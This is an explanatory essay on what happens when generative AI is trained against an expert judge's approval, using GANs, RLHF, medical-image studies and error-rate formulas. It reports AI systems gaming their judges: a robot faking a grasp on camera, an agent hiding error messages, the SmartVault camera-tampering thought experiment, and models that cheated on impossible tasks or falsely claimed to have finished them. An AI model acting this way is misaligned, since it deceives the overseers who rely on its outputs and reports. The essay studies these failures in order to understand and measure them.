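# When rewarding plausibility to experts rewards errors they cannot detect

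## The two objectives and the training methods that use them

Developers of generative AI (systems that produce images, text or other content) often measure quality by asking a knowledgeable judge, such as a doctor, a group of paid raters or another AI model, whether an output looks realistic or convincing. They use these verdicts to test finished systems and also as a reward, which is a score that training tries to increase. This approach suits tasks where people easily recognize good work but struggle to write down a rule for it. However, wrong outputs whose flaws the judge doesn't notice receive the same verdict as correct ones.

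In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues gave two general-purpose image models the findings from real radiology reports and asked for matching chest X-rays. One report described a 53-year-old man with an enlarged heart and a cardiothoracic ratio (heart width divided by chest width) of 0.65. Four radiologists then viewed generated and real X-rays one at a time and labeled each as real or AI-generated. They identified the generated X-rays only 45% of the time. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), reports that radiologists and AI models that read images had similar difficulty in a separate study.

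If a radiologist calls the generated X-ray of the 53-year-old man real, the image may be correct, with a heart of the right width and ribs and lungs that fit together. Or the heart may be too narrow for the report, and the radiologist missed it. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the images showed the disease correctly, so we don't know how often each happened. They did find that many verdicts depended on the viewing conditions. Some of the images came from a model that had altered a normal X-ray. When one of these had fooled a radiologist, the same radiologist saw it again beside a real X-ray of the disease and was told to pick out the AI-generated one. The radiologists succeeded in 1,379 of 1,690 trials, or about 82%, where guessing would give 50%.

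When a system passes such a test, we can say either that experts judge its output realistic or that they cannot spot its flaws. The first sounds like a goal a hospital might endorse, and the second sounds like a forger's goal. The central problem is whether the two differ for a training procedure that receives only the experts' verdict.

In practice, the two descriptions are easy to conflate. In *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), a radiologist examined 50 real and 50 generated lung nodules (small growths in the lung) and labeled 20 of the generated ones real. The paper describes this result in one sentence both as having "deceived the expert" and as evidence of "a high degree of visual fidelity."

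### Four outcomes of a verdict

Separating the two descriptions requires the ground truth, which is the fact that determines whether an output is correct, whether or not the judge has access to it. Each output is correct or wrong, and the judge accepts or rejects it.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Correct output approved | Correct output turned down |
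| **Output is wrong** | Undetected error | Error caught |

Three rates follow from the table. The acceptance rate is the share of all outputs that the judge approves. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs (the bottom row) that the judge approves. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs (the top row) that the judge turns down. An error is "undetected" only relative to a particular judge with a given amount of time, tools and information. For example, the same radiologists who had missed the X-rays caught most of them on a side-by-side viewing.

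The chest X-ray study's results can fill in the table if we count X-rays from real patients as correct and generated ones as wrong. The radiologists gave 1,280 verdicts on real X-rays and rejected 97, a false rejection rate of 7.6%. They gave 5,120 verdicts on generated X-rays and accepted 2,814, a miss rate of 55%. Overall they accepted 3,997 of 6,400, an acceptance rate of about 62%. The acceptance rate alone isn't enough to work out the other two rates, because it also depends on the mix of images, four-fifths of which were generated.

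If the ground truth is changed to "this X-ray shows the disease in the report," a generated image that accurately shows an enlarged heart moves from the bottom row of the table to the top. The counts for this new table do not exist. A developer can measure an acceptance rate just by asking the judge, but measuring the other two rates requires someone to establish the truth for at least a sample of outputs, which is often expensive and sometimes impossible.

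The term "false-positive rate" can mislead because papers use it for different errors. Wang and colleagues use it for the share of real X-rays that radiologists called synthetic, which is a false rejection rate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) uses it for the share of wrong answers that people marked correct, which is a miss rate.

### Realism and fidelity

Realism is how closely an output resembles genuine examples of its kind, while fidelity is how closely it matches the particular thing it should represent, such as one patient's anatomy. An image can therefore look fully genuine and still be inaccurate.

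Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, made this distinction for image restoration, the task of recovering a clean picture from a blurred or noisy one. They call realism "perceptual quality" and measure the lack of fidelity as "distortion." A restoration program could discard the blurred picture and return a real photograph chosen at random. No observer could distinguish its outputs from real photographs, because they would be real photographs, but they would have nothing to do with the originals. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019) makes the same point about a program that ignores the compressed file it is supposed to unpack. The medical equivalent would be scanner software that returned a real scan of somebody else. Blau and Michaeli also prove that, near the limit of what any method can achieve, a gain in one property requires a loss in the other, and they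 name medical imaging as a field where accuracy matters most.

Judging realism requires only the output, while judging fidelity also requires something to compare it with. In *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025), two radiologists compared generated X-rays with the report text used to generate them in 150 cases, on a scale from −2 (complete mismatch) to 2 (perfect match). One radiologist gave the paper's model, ChexGen, an average of 1.41 and the other gave it 0.49. They gave an older model, RoentGen, 0.73 and −0.14 respectively. Both preferred ChexGen, but they differed by almost a full point on how well its images matched the reports. Asking about fidelity is therefore better than asking about realism, but the answer still depends on a fallible judge. The lung nodule result concerns only realism, despite the phrase "visual fidelity," because the radiologist only had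 to label each nodule real or synthetic.

### Generative adversarial networks

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is the most literal use of a judge of realism in training. A GAN consists of two neural networks, which are programs whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The generator turns random numbers into, say, an image. The discriminator takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from a collection of real images instead of from the generator.

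Training alternates many times between updating the discriminator and updating the generator. First, the discriminator receives a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters so that its estimates rise for the real images and fall for the generated ones. Then the generator produces a new batch, and the procedure adjusts the generator's parameters to make the discriminator more likely to err. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each forcing the other to improve until the fakes pass for genuine.

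The discriminator acts as the judge during training, and the generator learns only from its feedback, without using real images in its own updates. This judge has two advantages over a human panel. It keeps learning, so a trick that worked at one stage may fail at the next. It is also trained with perfectly accurate information about which images are real, because the computer records which ones it generated. But this information covers only an image's origin. Nothing in the basic design checks whether a generated X-ray shows the disease on its label, and there is no particular patient for it to match. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, the generator reproduces the full range of real data and the discriminator can only guess, but this perfect realism does not establish fidelity.

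GANs remain common in medicine. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies of synthetic medical images published between January 2020 and September 2025, and 119 of them used GAN-based methods. Only 50 included any assessment by human readers. Diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, made up a growing share in recent years. In their basic training, the network learns to predict noise that developers have mixed into real images. This involves no judge, but developers can add one afterward.

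### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. For many tasks, no one knows how to write the reward as a formula. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early solution, developed with DeepMind, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. A person repeatedly watched two short clips of the robot and picked the one closer to a backflip. An algorithm found a reward function that best explained these choices, and the robot learned to score well on it. The training needed about 900 choices, which the person made in less than an hour.

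ChatGPT made the same idea widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, typically a second language model that reads text and outputs a single number for how good it is. Finally, they train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

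The second step deserves a closer look, because it is where human judgment turns into a number. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual setup. An annotator sees a query x and two candidate answers, y₁ and y₂, and chooses one. Researchers commonly describe such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which links them to the scores r as follows:

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

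If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If annotators regularly prefer a fluent false answer to a clumsy true one, a well-fitted reward model will give the false answer the higher score.

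In the third step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The human annotators influence this step indirectly, through the reward model trained on their judgments, which scores far more answers than people could. The reward model inherits the annotators' blind spots and can add mistakes of its own. It is trained on opinions, whereas a GAN's discriminator is trained on the known origin of each sample.

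Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training can optimize it too heavily, so developers add constraints. He also describes RLHF as one part of current practice, used largely for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers now also train models on tasks whose answers a program can check. Approval and correctness can differ when annotators judge factual claims, but they hardly differ on matters of tone, where the annotator's preference is close to being the ground truth.

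In 2017, OpenAI reported a simple example in which human evaluators watched video of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp on the video. The failure would have been obvious from a better angle. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical paper, studies this kind of failure in general. Training for observations that look good to a person can produce what the paper calls "deceptive inflation," performance that appears better than it is.

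### Testing a system and training it

A judge's verdicts deserve different weight depending on whether the judge only tests a finished system or also helps to train it. If developers build the system without consulting the judge, training does not select for errors that the judge would miss, and the judge catches some portion of them. When developers train against the judge's scores, every update favors whatever the judge approves, including any errors the judge overlooks. A high acceptance rate from that judge then partly measures how well the system has learned to win the judge's approval.

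*Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback* (Sun, Butte and colleagues, 2023) applies RLHF to a diffusion model that generates images of bone marrow cells. A pathologist inspected 3,936 generated images against seven criteria, such as the size of the cell and the shape of its nucleus, and marked each image plausible or implausible. A reward model learned to predict these verdicts, and its scores then guided further training of the diffusion model. Afterward, an expert rated 400 images from the original model and 400 from the retrained one. The share rated plausible rose from 21% to 75%.

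Sun and colleagues interpret this rise as success in learning the pathologist's preferences, since the evaluator applied the same standard that the reward model had learned. That standard also varied somewhat. In the first round the pathologist accepted 1,484 of the 3,936 images, or 38%, but the same original model later scored 21%.

A second test relied less on opinion. The researchers trained programs on generated images alone to identify cell types, then tested them on real images whose cell types experts had already agreed on. The F1 score, which combines the share of cells of each type that a program finds with how often its labels are right, rose from 60 without the pathologist's feedback to 76 with it. Programs trained on real images scored 79. This is good evidence that training on an expert's approval can improve more than how the images look. Part of the gain came from known facts,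 because the reward model also learned from real images that the researchers had deliberately paired with wrong cell types. Without those images, the score was 72.

In *CRAFT*, Chung, El Darzi and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that in medical imaging "visual realism is insufficient," and they use different judges for training and testing. Their training reward comes from MedSigLIP, an AI model that measures how well a medical image matches a text, including a checklist of the signs of each disease. They tested with a related model, SigLIP, and then with MetaCLIP2, which comes from a different family, in case the generator had merely learned the quirks of its training judge. Their method kept its lead under both. Two physicians who did not know which method had produced which image also ranked it first in 67% of 100 chest X-ray cases.

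Changing the judge guards against errors that only the first judge would miss, but offers little protection against errors that both miss. A ranking by preference also does not count errors. Chung and colleagues point out that the classifier test is limited too, because generated images can help to train a diagnostic program while still containing artifacts. They describe their automated score as a proxy that cannot replace expert review, and the physicians' rankings as supporting evidence from two raters and one type of scan.

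## Why acceptance by a fixed judge does not separate correct from convincing

A system trained on a judge's verdicts can raise its acceptance rate by producing correct outputs more often, or by more often producing wrong outputs that the judge misses. A short formula gives the contribution of each and shows why a developer cannot tell from the acceptance rate alone which one happened.

### The acceptance formula

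Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, f the false rejection rate and m the miss rate. The judge accepts a fraction 1 − f of the correct outputs and a fraction m of the wrong ones, so the acceptance rate A is

A = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)m

Suppose 60% of a system's outputs are correct, and the judge rejects 10% of correct outputs and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. Out of 100 outputs, the judge accepts 66: 54 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 incorrect ones. Training then raises the acceptance rate to 75%. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

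| | Share correct (p) | Miss rate (m) | Acceptance rate (A) | Wrong outputs among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 66% | 18% |
| More outputs are correct | 75% | 30% | 75% | 10% |
| Errors are harder to spot | 60% | 52.5% | 75% | 28% |

A developer who sees only the judge's verdicts sees the same nine-point gain in both cases, but the share of errors among the accepted outputs has fallen by almost half in one and risen by half in the other.

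The share of errors a judge misses depends on which errors the system makes, so it can change even when the judge's skill and standard stay the same. Suppose a judge catches every crude error and misses 60% of subtle ones. If half the system's errors are crude and half are subtle, the judge misses 30% of all errors. If training then replaces most of the crude errors with subtle ones, so that seven-eighths are subtle, the judge misses 52.5%.

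The formula can also be written as A = p + (1 − p)m − pf, which is the share of correct outputs, plus the errors the judge accepts, minus the correct outputs it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that grade other models' answers, and its main example has the same error rates, 10% and 30%. With such a judge, the acceptance rate overstates the share of correct answers when that share is below 75% and understates it when it is above. At 75% the two kinds of mistake cancel, which is why the acceptance rate in the second row of the table happens to be accurate.

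### What the reward pays for

Differentiating the formula shows how much the acceptance rate rises for a small improvement of each kind:

∂A/∂p = 1 − f − m

∂A/∂m = 1 − p

The first expression is the reward for correctness. When a wrong output becomes correct, its chance of acceptance rises from m to 1 − f, a gain of 1 − f − m. The second is the reward for convincingness. It equals the share of outputs that are wrong, because a higher miss rate affects only those. In the example above, before training, a one-point rise in correctness adds 0.6 points to the acceptance rate, and a one-point rise in the miss rate adds 0.4.

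A one-point gain in correctness raises acceptance more than a one-point gain in convincingness whenever p is greater than f + m. Hard tasks favor convincingness because p is low. If only 20% of outputs are correct and the judge stays the same, a one-point gain in correctness still raises acceptance by 0.6 points, but the same gain in convincingness raises it by 0.8. A weak judge has a similar effect. With 60% of outputs correct and a miss rate of 60%, the increases are 0.3 points for correctness and 0.4 for convincingness.

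Progress on either correctness or convincingness also weakens the incentive to improve the other. When the share of correct outputs rises to 75%, the reward for convincingness drops to 0.25 because there are fewer errors left to disguise. When the miss rate rises to 52.5% instead, the reward for correctness drops to 0.375, slightly below the 0.4 for convincingness, even though the same judge at first rewarded correctness more.

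These rates don't measure how difficult each improvement is. A system that could easily learn the task may become more correct even where convincingness raises acceptance more per point, while one that has reached the limit of its ability may only make its errors more convincing. A third way to raise acceptance is to make correct outputs easier to recognize, which lowers f and adds p per point. Laying out the working clearly may do this, and it often helps the reader too.

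Real judges can reward correctness very weakly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured 1 − f − m, which statisticians call Youden's J, for language models grading answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with known answers. On mathematics questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.40 when grading Gemma 3 and 0.52 when grading Qwen 2.5. On biology questions, it scored 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, the latter with a margin of error that includes zero. At 0.09, a ten-point rise in the share of correct answers would add about one point to the acceptance rate. Fiedler studied evaluation and did not train any model on these verdicts, but a developer who trained Gemma on the biology verdicts would barely reward it for correct answers.

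### When the best-scoring output is still correct

Training against an imperfect judge can still produce correct answers. On a given question, a system that fully maximizes acceptance gives the answer that the judge is most likely to accept, out of those the system can produce. That answer is correct if at least one correct answer among them is more likely to be accepted than every wrong one.

A poor judge can meet this condition. If it accepts the best correct answer only 60% of the time but accepts no wrong answer more than 50% of the time, its verdicts will be noisy and training will be slow, but the top-scoring answer will be correct. A judge with a very low miss rate can still fail the condition. If it rejects 10% of correct answers but always accepts one rare kind of wrong answer, that wrong answer scores 100% and correct answers score 90%. The average miss rate is low only because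 the error is rare, and it rises once training finds the error.

The average rates f and m therefore describe how a judge performs on a system's current outputs, while the end point of training depends on the most convincing error the system can find. This may help explain why the pathologist's feedback on bone marrow images improved the programs trained on those images. The criteria concerned visible features, and probably few wrong images looked better to a trained eye than one that got those features right.

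### Outputs that look the same to the judge

The hardest case is a tie, where a correct output and a wrong one give the judge the same impression. David Blackwell's theory of statistical experiments makes the consequences precise. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses "experiment" for any procedure that yields an observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown truth. A judge's look at an output is such an experiment, and the unknown truth is whether the output is correct.

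A small example from QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture, has two possible truths and three possible observations. Applied to a judge, with labels added for the observations, its numbers are:

| | Looks clean | Looks unclear | Looks suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| **Output is wrong** | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Suppose the judge accepts outputs that look clean, rejects those that look suspicious and tosses a coin for the rest. The judge then accepts 60% + 15% = 75% of correct outputs and 10% + 15% = 25% of wrong ones. The verdict is what Blackwell's successors call a garbling of the observation, meaning that anyone who has the observation can produce the verdict by discarding detail or adding randomness. In this case, no procedure can recreate the three-way observation from the verdict alone.

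By Blackwell's theorem, nobody can make better decisions with a garbled signal than with the original, whatever the decision or the stakes. Conversely, if one signal is at least as useful as another for every possible decision, the second must be a garbling of the first. Blackwell proved the converse in 1951 for two possible truths, which covers the correct-or-wrong case.

In training, the truth about an output affects how it looks to the judge, the look affects the verdict, and the verdict becomes the reward. Information about correctness can get lost at each step, and no later step can restore it. Now take one correct output and one wrong output that produce the same looks with the same probabilities. For each output, the chance of acceptance is the sum, over all possible looks, of

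(chance of that look) × (chance that the judge accepts an output with that look)

When a fixed judge gives the same verdicts to a correct output and a convincing but wrong one, both earn the same reward. Collecting more verdicts, averaging them or fitting a larger reward model to them does not help, because the verdicts do not distinguish the two outputs. The reward therefore does not favor the correct output, and which one the model produces depends on other things, such as which was more common before training or is easier to generate.

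Asking the judge to be stricter does not solve this either. In the example, a strict judge who accepts only clean-looking outputs has a false rejection rate f of 40% and a miss rate m of 10%. A lenient judge who also accepts unclear outputs has rates of 10% and 40%. For both judges, and for the judge with the coin, the reward for correctness is 1 − f − m = 0.5. Blackwell (1953) notes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that with two possible truths, every way of comparing experiments comes down to the two kinds of error. A judge has a better view of the outputs only if it can lower one error rate without raising the other. A second camera angle might allow that, but a stricter instruction lowers the miss rate only by raising the false rejection rate.

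The theorem applies to what the judge perceives, which can be much less than the output contains. Two X-rays may differ in thousands of pixels and still look the same to a tired radiologist. The benefit of better judging therefore depends on why the judge missed the difference.

### Three meanings of "cannot spot"

People who say experts "cannot spot" an error may mean only that the experts did not spot it on that occasion. Radiologists who had missed generated chest X-rays could usually see the difference when they viewed images side by side.

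In a stronger sense, "cannot detect" means that this particular judge could not have found the error even with more time or better tools. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate teaching videos. One video on cell division placed DNA copying in prophase I, though it happens earlier, in the S phase of interphase. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Replaying the video would not have helped that rater, though a textbook might have, if the rater had thought to doubt the claim. A biologist could have caught the mistake immediately.

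In the strongest sense, an error is undetectable if no expert could find it from any evidence available at the time. For example, a forecast about next year may be wrong before anyone can show it, or an argument may depend on a physical effect that nobody has discovered.

The right remedy depends on why the judge cannot detect an error. Better working conditions reduce oversights, and a better-qualified judge can fill gaps in one person's knowledge. For errors that no current expert can detect, the information must come from elsewhere, such as later events or the AI system itself. A single acceptance rate combines all three cases, so a high rate is little help in determining which remedy would reveal the errors.

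### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, use a thought experiment to trace this problem from ordinary oversights to errors beyond human knowledge. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a high-security building called the SmartVault. The system predicts what the security camera would show after each of many possible plans. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos they would rate highly.

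A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera can produce exactly the same video as a plan that protects the diamond. Plans with the same video get the same rating, for the reason given by Blackwell's theorem, so the ratings cannot steer the system toward protecting the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues propose a possible solution, which is to train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the system's internal calculations. Those calculations must somehow reflect the tampering if the system correctly predicts that a tampered camera will show a diamond. Developers need questions with reliable answers to train the reporter, so they use simple situations that people fully understand.

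Two different reporters would score perfectly on those questions. The direct translator puts the system's internal picture of events into plain language. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that. They agree in every situation that people understand. But when the diamond disappears behind a tampered camera, the translator answers that it is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there. If the people who write the training answers make mistakes, the simulator has an advantage because it reproduces them.

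The obvious response is to find a better judge, and Christiano and colleagues work through several:

- **A person who knows the trick.** Someone operates the vault, tries to fool the observers and then supplies the true answers. The operator might exploit one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software while the observers check three others. This exposes errors that people overlooked but could have understood. However, a reporter that simulates a more careful person, one who checks all hundred weaknesses, would also give perfect answers.
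- **People with AI assistants.** The assistants help people to learn new science, which exposes errors that the original judges lacked the knowledge to find. A reporter that simulates these better-informed people would again give perfect answers.
- **Errors beyond the improved judges.** The system might corrupt the camera's memory through an effect in its transistors that even the assisted experts do not understand. The two reporters would disagree here, but nobody could write a correct training answer.

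Each better judge exposes more errors but also sets a higher standard that a simulator could imitate. "Correct" and "looks correct to the best available judge" still coincide on every labeled example.

This is an argument about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method once they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, and they say it is not obvious which reporter training would find. They also think that installing many independent sensors is sensible, though they do not want to depend on it for very capable systems. The thought experiment shows that perfect results on the questions people can check do not settle how a system will behave on the rest, but it does not imply that training on human judgments will fail in practice.

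### Judges who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* models RLHF mathematically when the human evaluator has only partial information. In one example, an AI agent installs software by typing commands, and a person compares records of its work. The installation fails in both records, but the error message is visible in only one. In the other, the agent has sent error messages to a location where the person will not see them. The person knows that a record without visible errors could mean either that nothing went wrong or that something is hidden. If the person tends to assume that nothing went wrong, they prefer that record, and the agent learns from training to hide its errors.

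In the model, the person forms a belief about what happened from what they can see, and scores the record by the value they expect under that belief. Training then maximizes this apparent value. For any behavior, the overestimation error is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. On average,

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

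If the behavior that looks best differs in true value from the behavior that is truly best, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. The gap between its apparent and true value is therefore larger, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Increased overestimation is deceptive inflation. The paper calls reduced underestimation "overjustification" when the system gives up true value to make a good impression, for example by filling the record with unnecessary detail.

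The acceptance formula is a special case. If a correct output is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the judge only accepts or rejects, then average overestimation is (1 − p)m and average underestimation is pf, where p is the share of correct outputs, m is the false acceptance rate and f is the false rejection rate. Overjustification shows that lowering the false rejection rate can do harm. For example, a judge might reject 10% of correct outputs and accept 30% of wrong ones. If the system puts so much effort into reassuring explanations that the judge stops rejecting correct outputs, but the share of correct outputs falls from 60% to 56%, the acceptance rate rises from 66% to about 69% even though the system has become worse.

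In the model, the problem disappears if the person knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly. Apparent and true value then agree on average, because someone who knows that the agent hides errors would not trust a clean record. The paper calls this case unrealistic. Developers who know how the person interprets observations can also correct for it. This sometimes recovers the true values completely, but in other situations different sets of values would lead to exactly the same choices, and no correction can tell them apart.

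These results assume a judge who is consistent and competent and lacks only information. Tired or unqualified judges would presumably do no better. The theorem also gives only the direction of the change, so the size of the effect in a real system has to be measured.

### Estimating the miss rate

Developers can measure a judge's miss rate by planting errors and counting how many the judge misses. They can also give a sample of outputs to a second judge who has more time, more expertise or access to the answer. Or they can wait for outcomes, such as a surgical finding that confirms or refutes a diagnosis.

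Dong and colleagues showed the 12 experts scores from EduPanel, an AI system that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. They had replaced some of the scores with ones that were at least two points off. They warned the experts that EduPanel could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors. The experts rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as flagging the score as wrong. They flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the scores that were approximately right.

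In the formula, m is 56%, f is 10%, and the reward for correctness is 1 − 0.10 − 0.56 = 0.34. If developers trained a scoring system on these experts' approval, a one-point gain in convincingness would raise approval more than a one-point gain in correctness until about two-thirds of the scores were right. The exact numbers depend on counting a neutral rating of 3 as acceptance. A stricter cutoff would catch more errors but also produce more false alarms.

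Once f and m are known, the acceptance formula can be solved for the share of correct outputs. Since A = m + p(1 − f − m),

p = (A − m) / (1 − f − m)

If the experts pass 70% of a system's scores, the estimated share of correct scores is (0.70 − 0.56) / 0.34, or about 41%. Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that it fails when the test is equally likely to be positive for people with and without the disease. Then f + m = 1, so the denominator is zero and the results carry no information.

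The estimate becomes fragile well before that point, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. If the measured acceptance rate is three points too high, the estimate of p is off by five points when 1 − f − m is 0.6, and by more than 30 points when it is 0.09. Uncertainty about f and m adds further error. With error rates of 10% and 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that in one typical case a developer needs about 200 answers labeled by both people and the AI judge to narrow p to a range of ten percentage points. They treat the human labels as the truth, so the result does not reflect errors that people also miss.

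A more serious problem arises when f and m come from a different system than the one under evaluation. Suppose a developer measures a miss rate of 30% before training, and training then raises it to 52.5% without making any more outputs correct, so that the acceptance rate is now 75%. With the new miss rate, the formula gives the true share of correct outputs, (0.75 − 0.525) / 0.375 = 60%. With the old one, it gives (0.75 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 75%, because it counts the whole gain in convincingness as a gain in correctness.

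Fiedler found a failure of this kind with two real models on the biology questions. Using one set of judge error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was more accurate. In a simulation where the judge's quality differed substantially between models, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the raw acceptance rates. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before sharing any error rates. For a system in training, this means measuring the judge again after training, on the new system's outputs.

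Later outcomes do not depend on anyone's opinion, but they often exist only for outputs that the judge accepted, because people act on those. We can use these outcomes to calculate the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is 28% in the last row of the first table and may be the most important number for a user. To calculate the miss rate, we would also need to know how many of the rejected outputs were wrong.

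### Estimating errors from two readers

When nobody knows the truth, two independent readers can provide a rough estimate of how many errors a document contains. Suppose one reader finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reader found 10 of the first reader's 20, which suggests a catch rate of about 50%. The second reader's 15 errors would then be about half of the total, which makes the total about 30. Together the readers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

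The calculation assumes that an error found by one reader is no easier than average for the other. Readers with similar training often break this assumption because they catch and miss the same errors. Suppose the document contains another 20 errors that neither reader can recognize. The two lists and the estimate of 30 would stay the same, but the true total would be 50, and the first reader's miss rate would be 60% rather than the estimated 33%.

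In an extreme case, the video on cell division, none of the 12 readers noticed the mistake, so any estimate based on overlap would have counted it as zero. EduPanel flagged it, which suggests that adding a reader with different weaknesses can help more than adding another similar one. Dong and colleagues identified 16 ratings in which the final reference score differed clearly from the experts' average in the direction of the AI's assessment. They treat 16 as an upper limit on the problems that the AI noticed and the experts overlooked. The researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments, so some of these cases may reflect the AI's influence rather than an oversight by the experts.

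### Planted errors and errors that survive training

Planted errors may be easier to catch than the errors that remain after training. Whoever plants an error has to know that it is wrong, which rules out errors beyond current knowledge. Researchers also tend to choose errors with a clear answer. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that the experts could verify from the video alone and clearly agreed on. This made the test fair to the experts, but it also excluded mistakes like the one about DNA. Planted errors have also usually not been filtered by the judge, whereas a trained system has had many rounds of feedback on which of its errors the judge rejects.

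The bias can go the other way. Someone planting errors who studies the judge's habits, like the operator of the SmartVault, can make them harder to find than a system's ordinary mistakes. A catch rate for planted errors is therefore most informative about a trained system when the planted errors resemble that system's own.

Some developers hope to use AI agents for research on AI safety. Much of this research consists of judgments that even experts get wrong in systematic ways, such as whether an experiment on one model is evidence about another. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the others, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. They add that AI systems may make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. For instance,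 an agent testing whether a model schemes might name the file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model, which a human researcher is unlikely to do.

Their paper argues that this effect exists but does not measure it. Its main premises, however, can be compared with data. One premise is that some errors are harder to catch than others. The EduPanel experiment supports this, since the experts caught 29% of planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off.

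If a system's errors start out evenly divided among the three sizes, and each round of training keeps errors of each size in proportion to how often the experts miss them, the overall miss rate rises from 58% to 66% after five rounds and 69% after ten, when 86% of the errors are two points off. It can never exceed 71%, the miss rate for the smallest errors. This selection works in the direction that Bowkis and colleagues describe, but the size of the effect depends on how unevenly the judge catches different errors. If there is also a kind of error that every reviewer misses, like the one about DNA, the limit is 100%.

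One objection is that the errors that were hardest to catch in this experiment were also the smallest. Selection would then leave a system with milder mistakes, which is partly good. But the mistake about DNA, a plain factual error in a lesson on DNA, shows that detectability and harm don't always go together.

The argument also concerns which errors remain, not how many. Suppose training raises the share of correct outputs from 60% to 90%, while the miss rate, the share of errors that reviewers fail to catch, doubles from 30% to 60%. Undetected errors still fall from 12 to 6 per 100 outputs, because total errors fall from 40 to 10. Reviewers would be right to trust the system more, and to expect to catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Whether training makes a system more dangerous overall depends on whether the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

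Tasks that a system cannot do are the least favorable case, because p stays at zero and the reward for convincingness is at its maximum, 1. The system can then gain acceptance only by appearing to succeed. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These results fit the formula but do not establish that rewards from a fallible judge caused the behavior. The testers knew the tasks were impossible, so they could identify every claim of success as false.

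Bowkis and colleagues observe that in most fields, errors that get past reviewers come to light later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give up the idea. Safety research may not always allow such a correction, because the first sign of a mistaken assessment could be the release of a dangerous system. It is therefore especially important to measure the miss rate directly, by having judges review a system's own errors before and after training. Researchers did this in 2024 with language models trained by RLHF.

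## What tests of realism in generated images measure

In a visual Turing test, people label images as real or generated. Researchers know where each image came from, so they can directly measure a judge's two error rates: the miss rate m, which is the share of generated images called real, and the false rejection rate f, which is the share of real images called generated. It is less obvious what researchers can infer about the generator from these rates.

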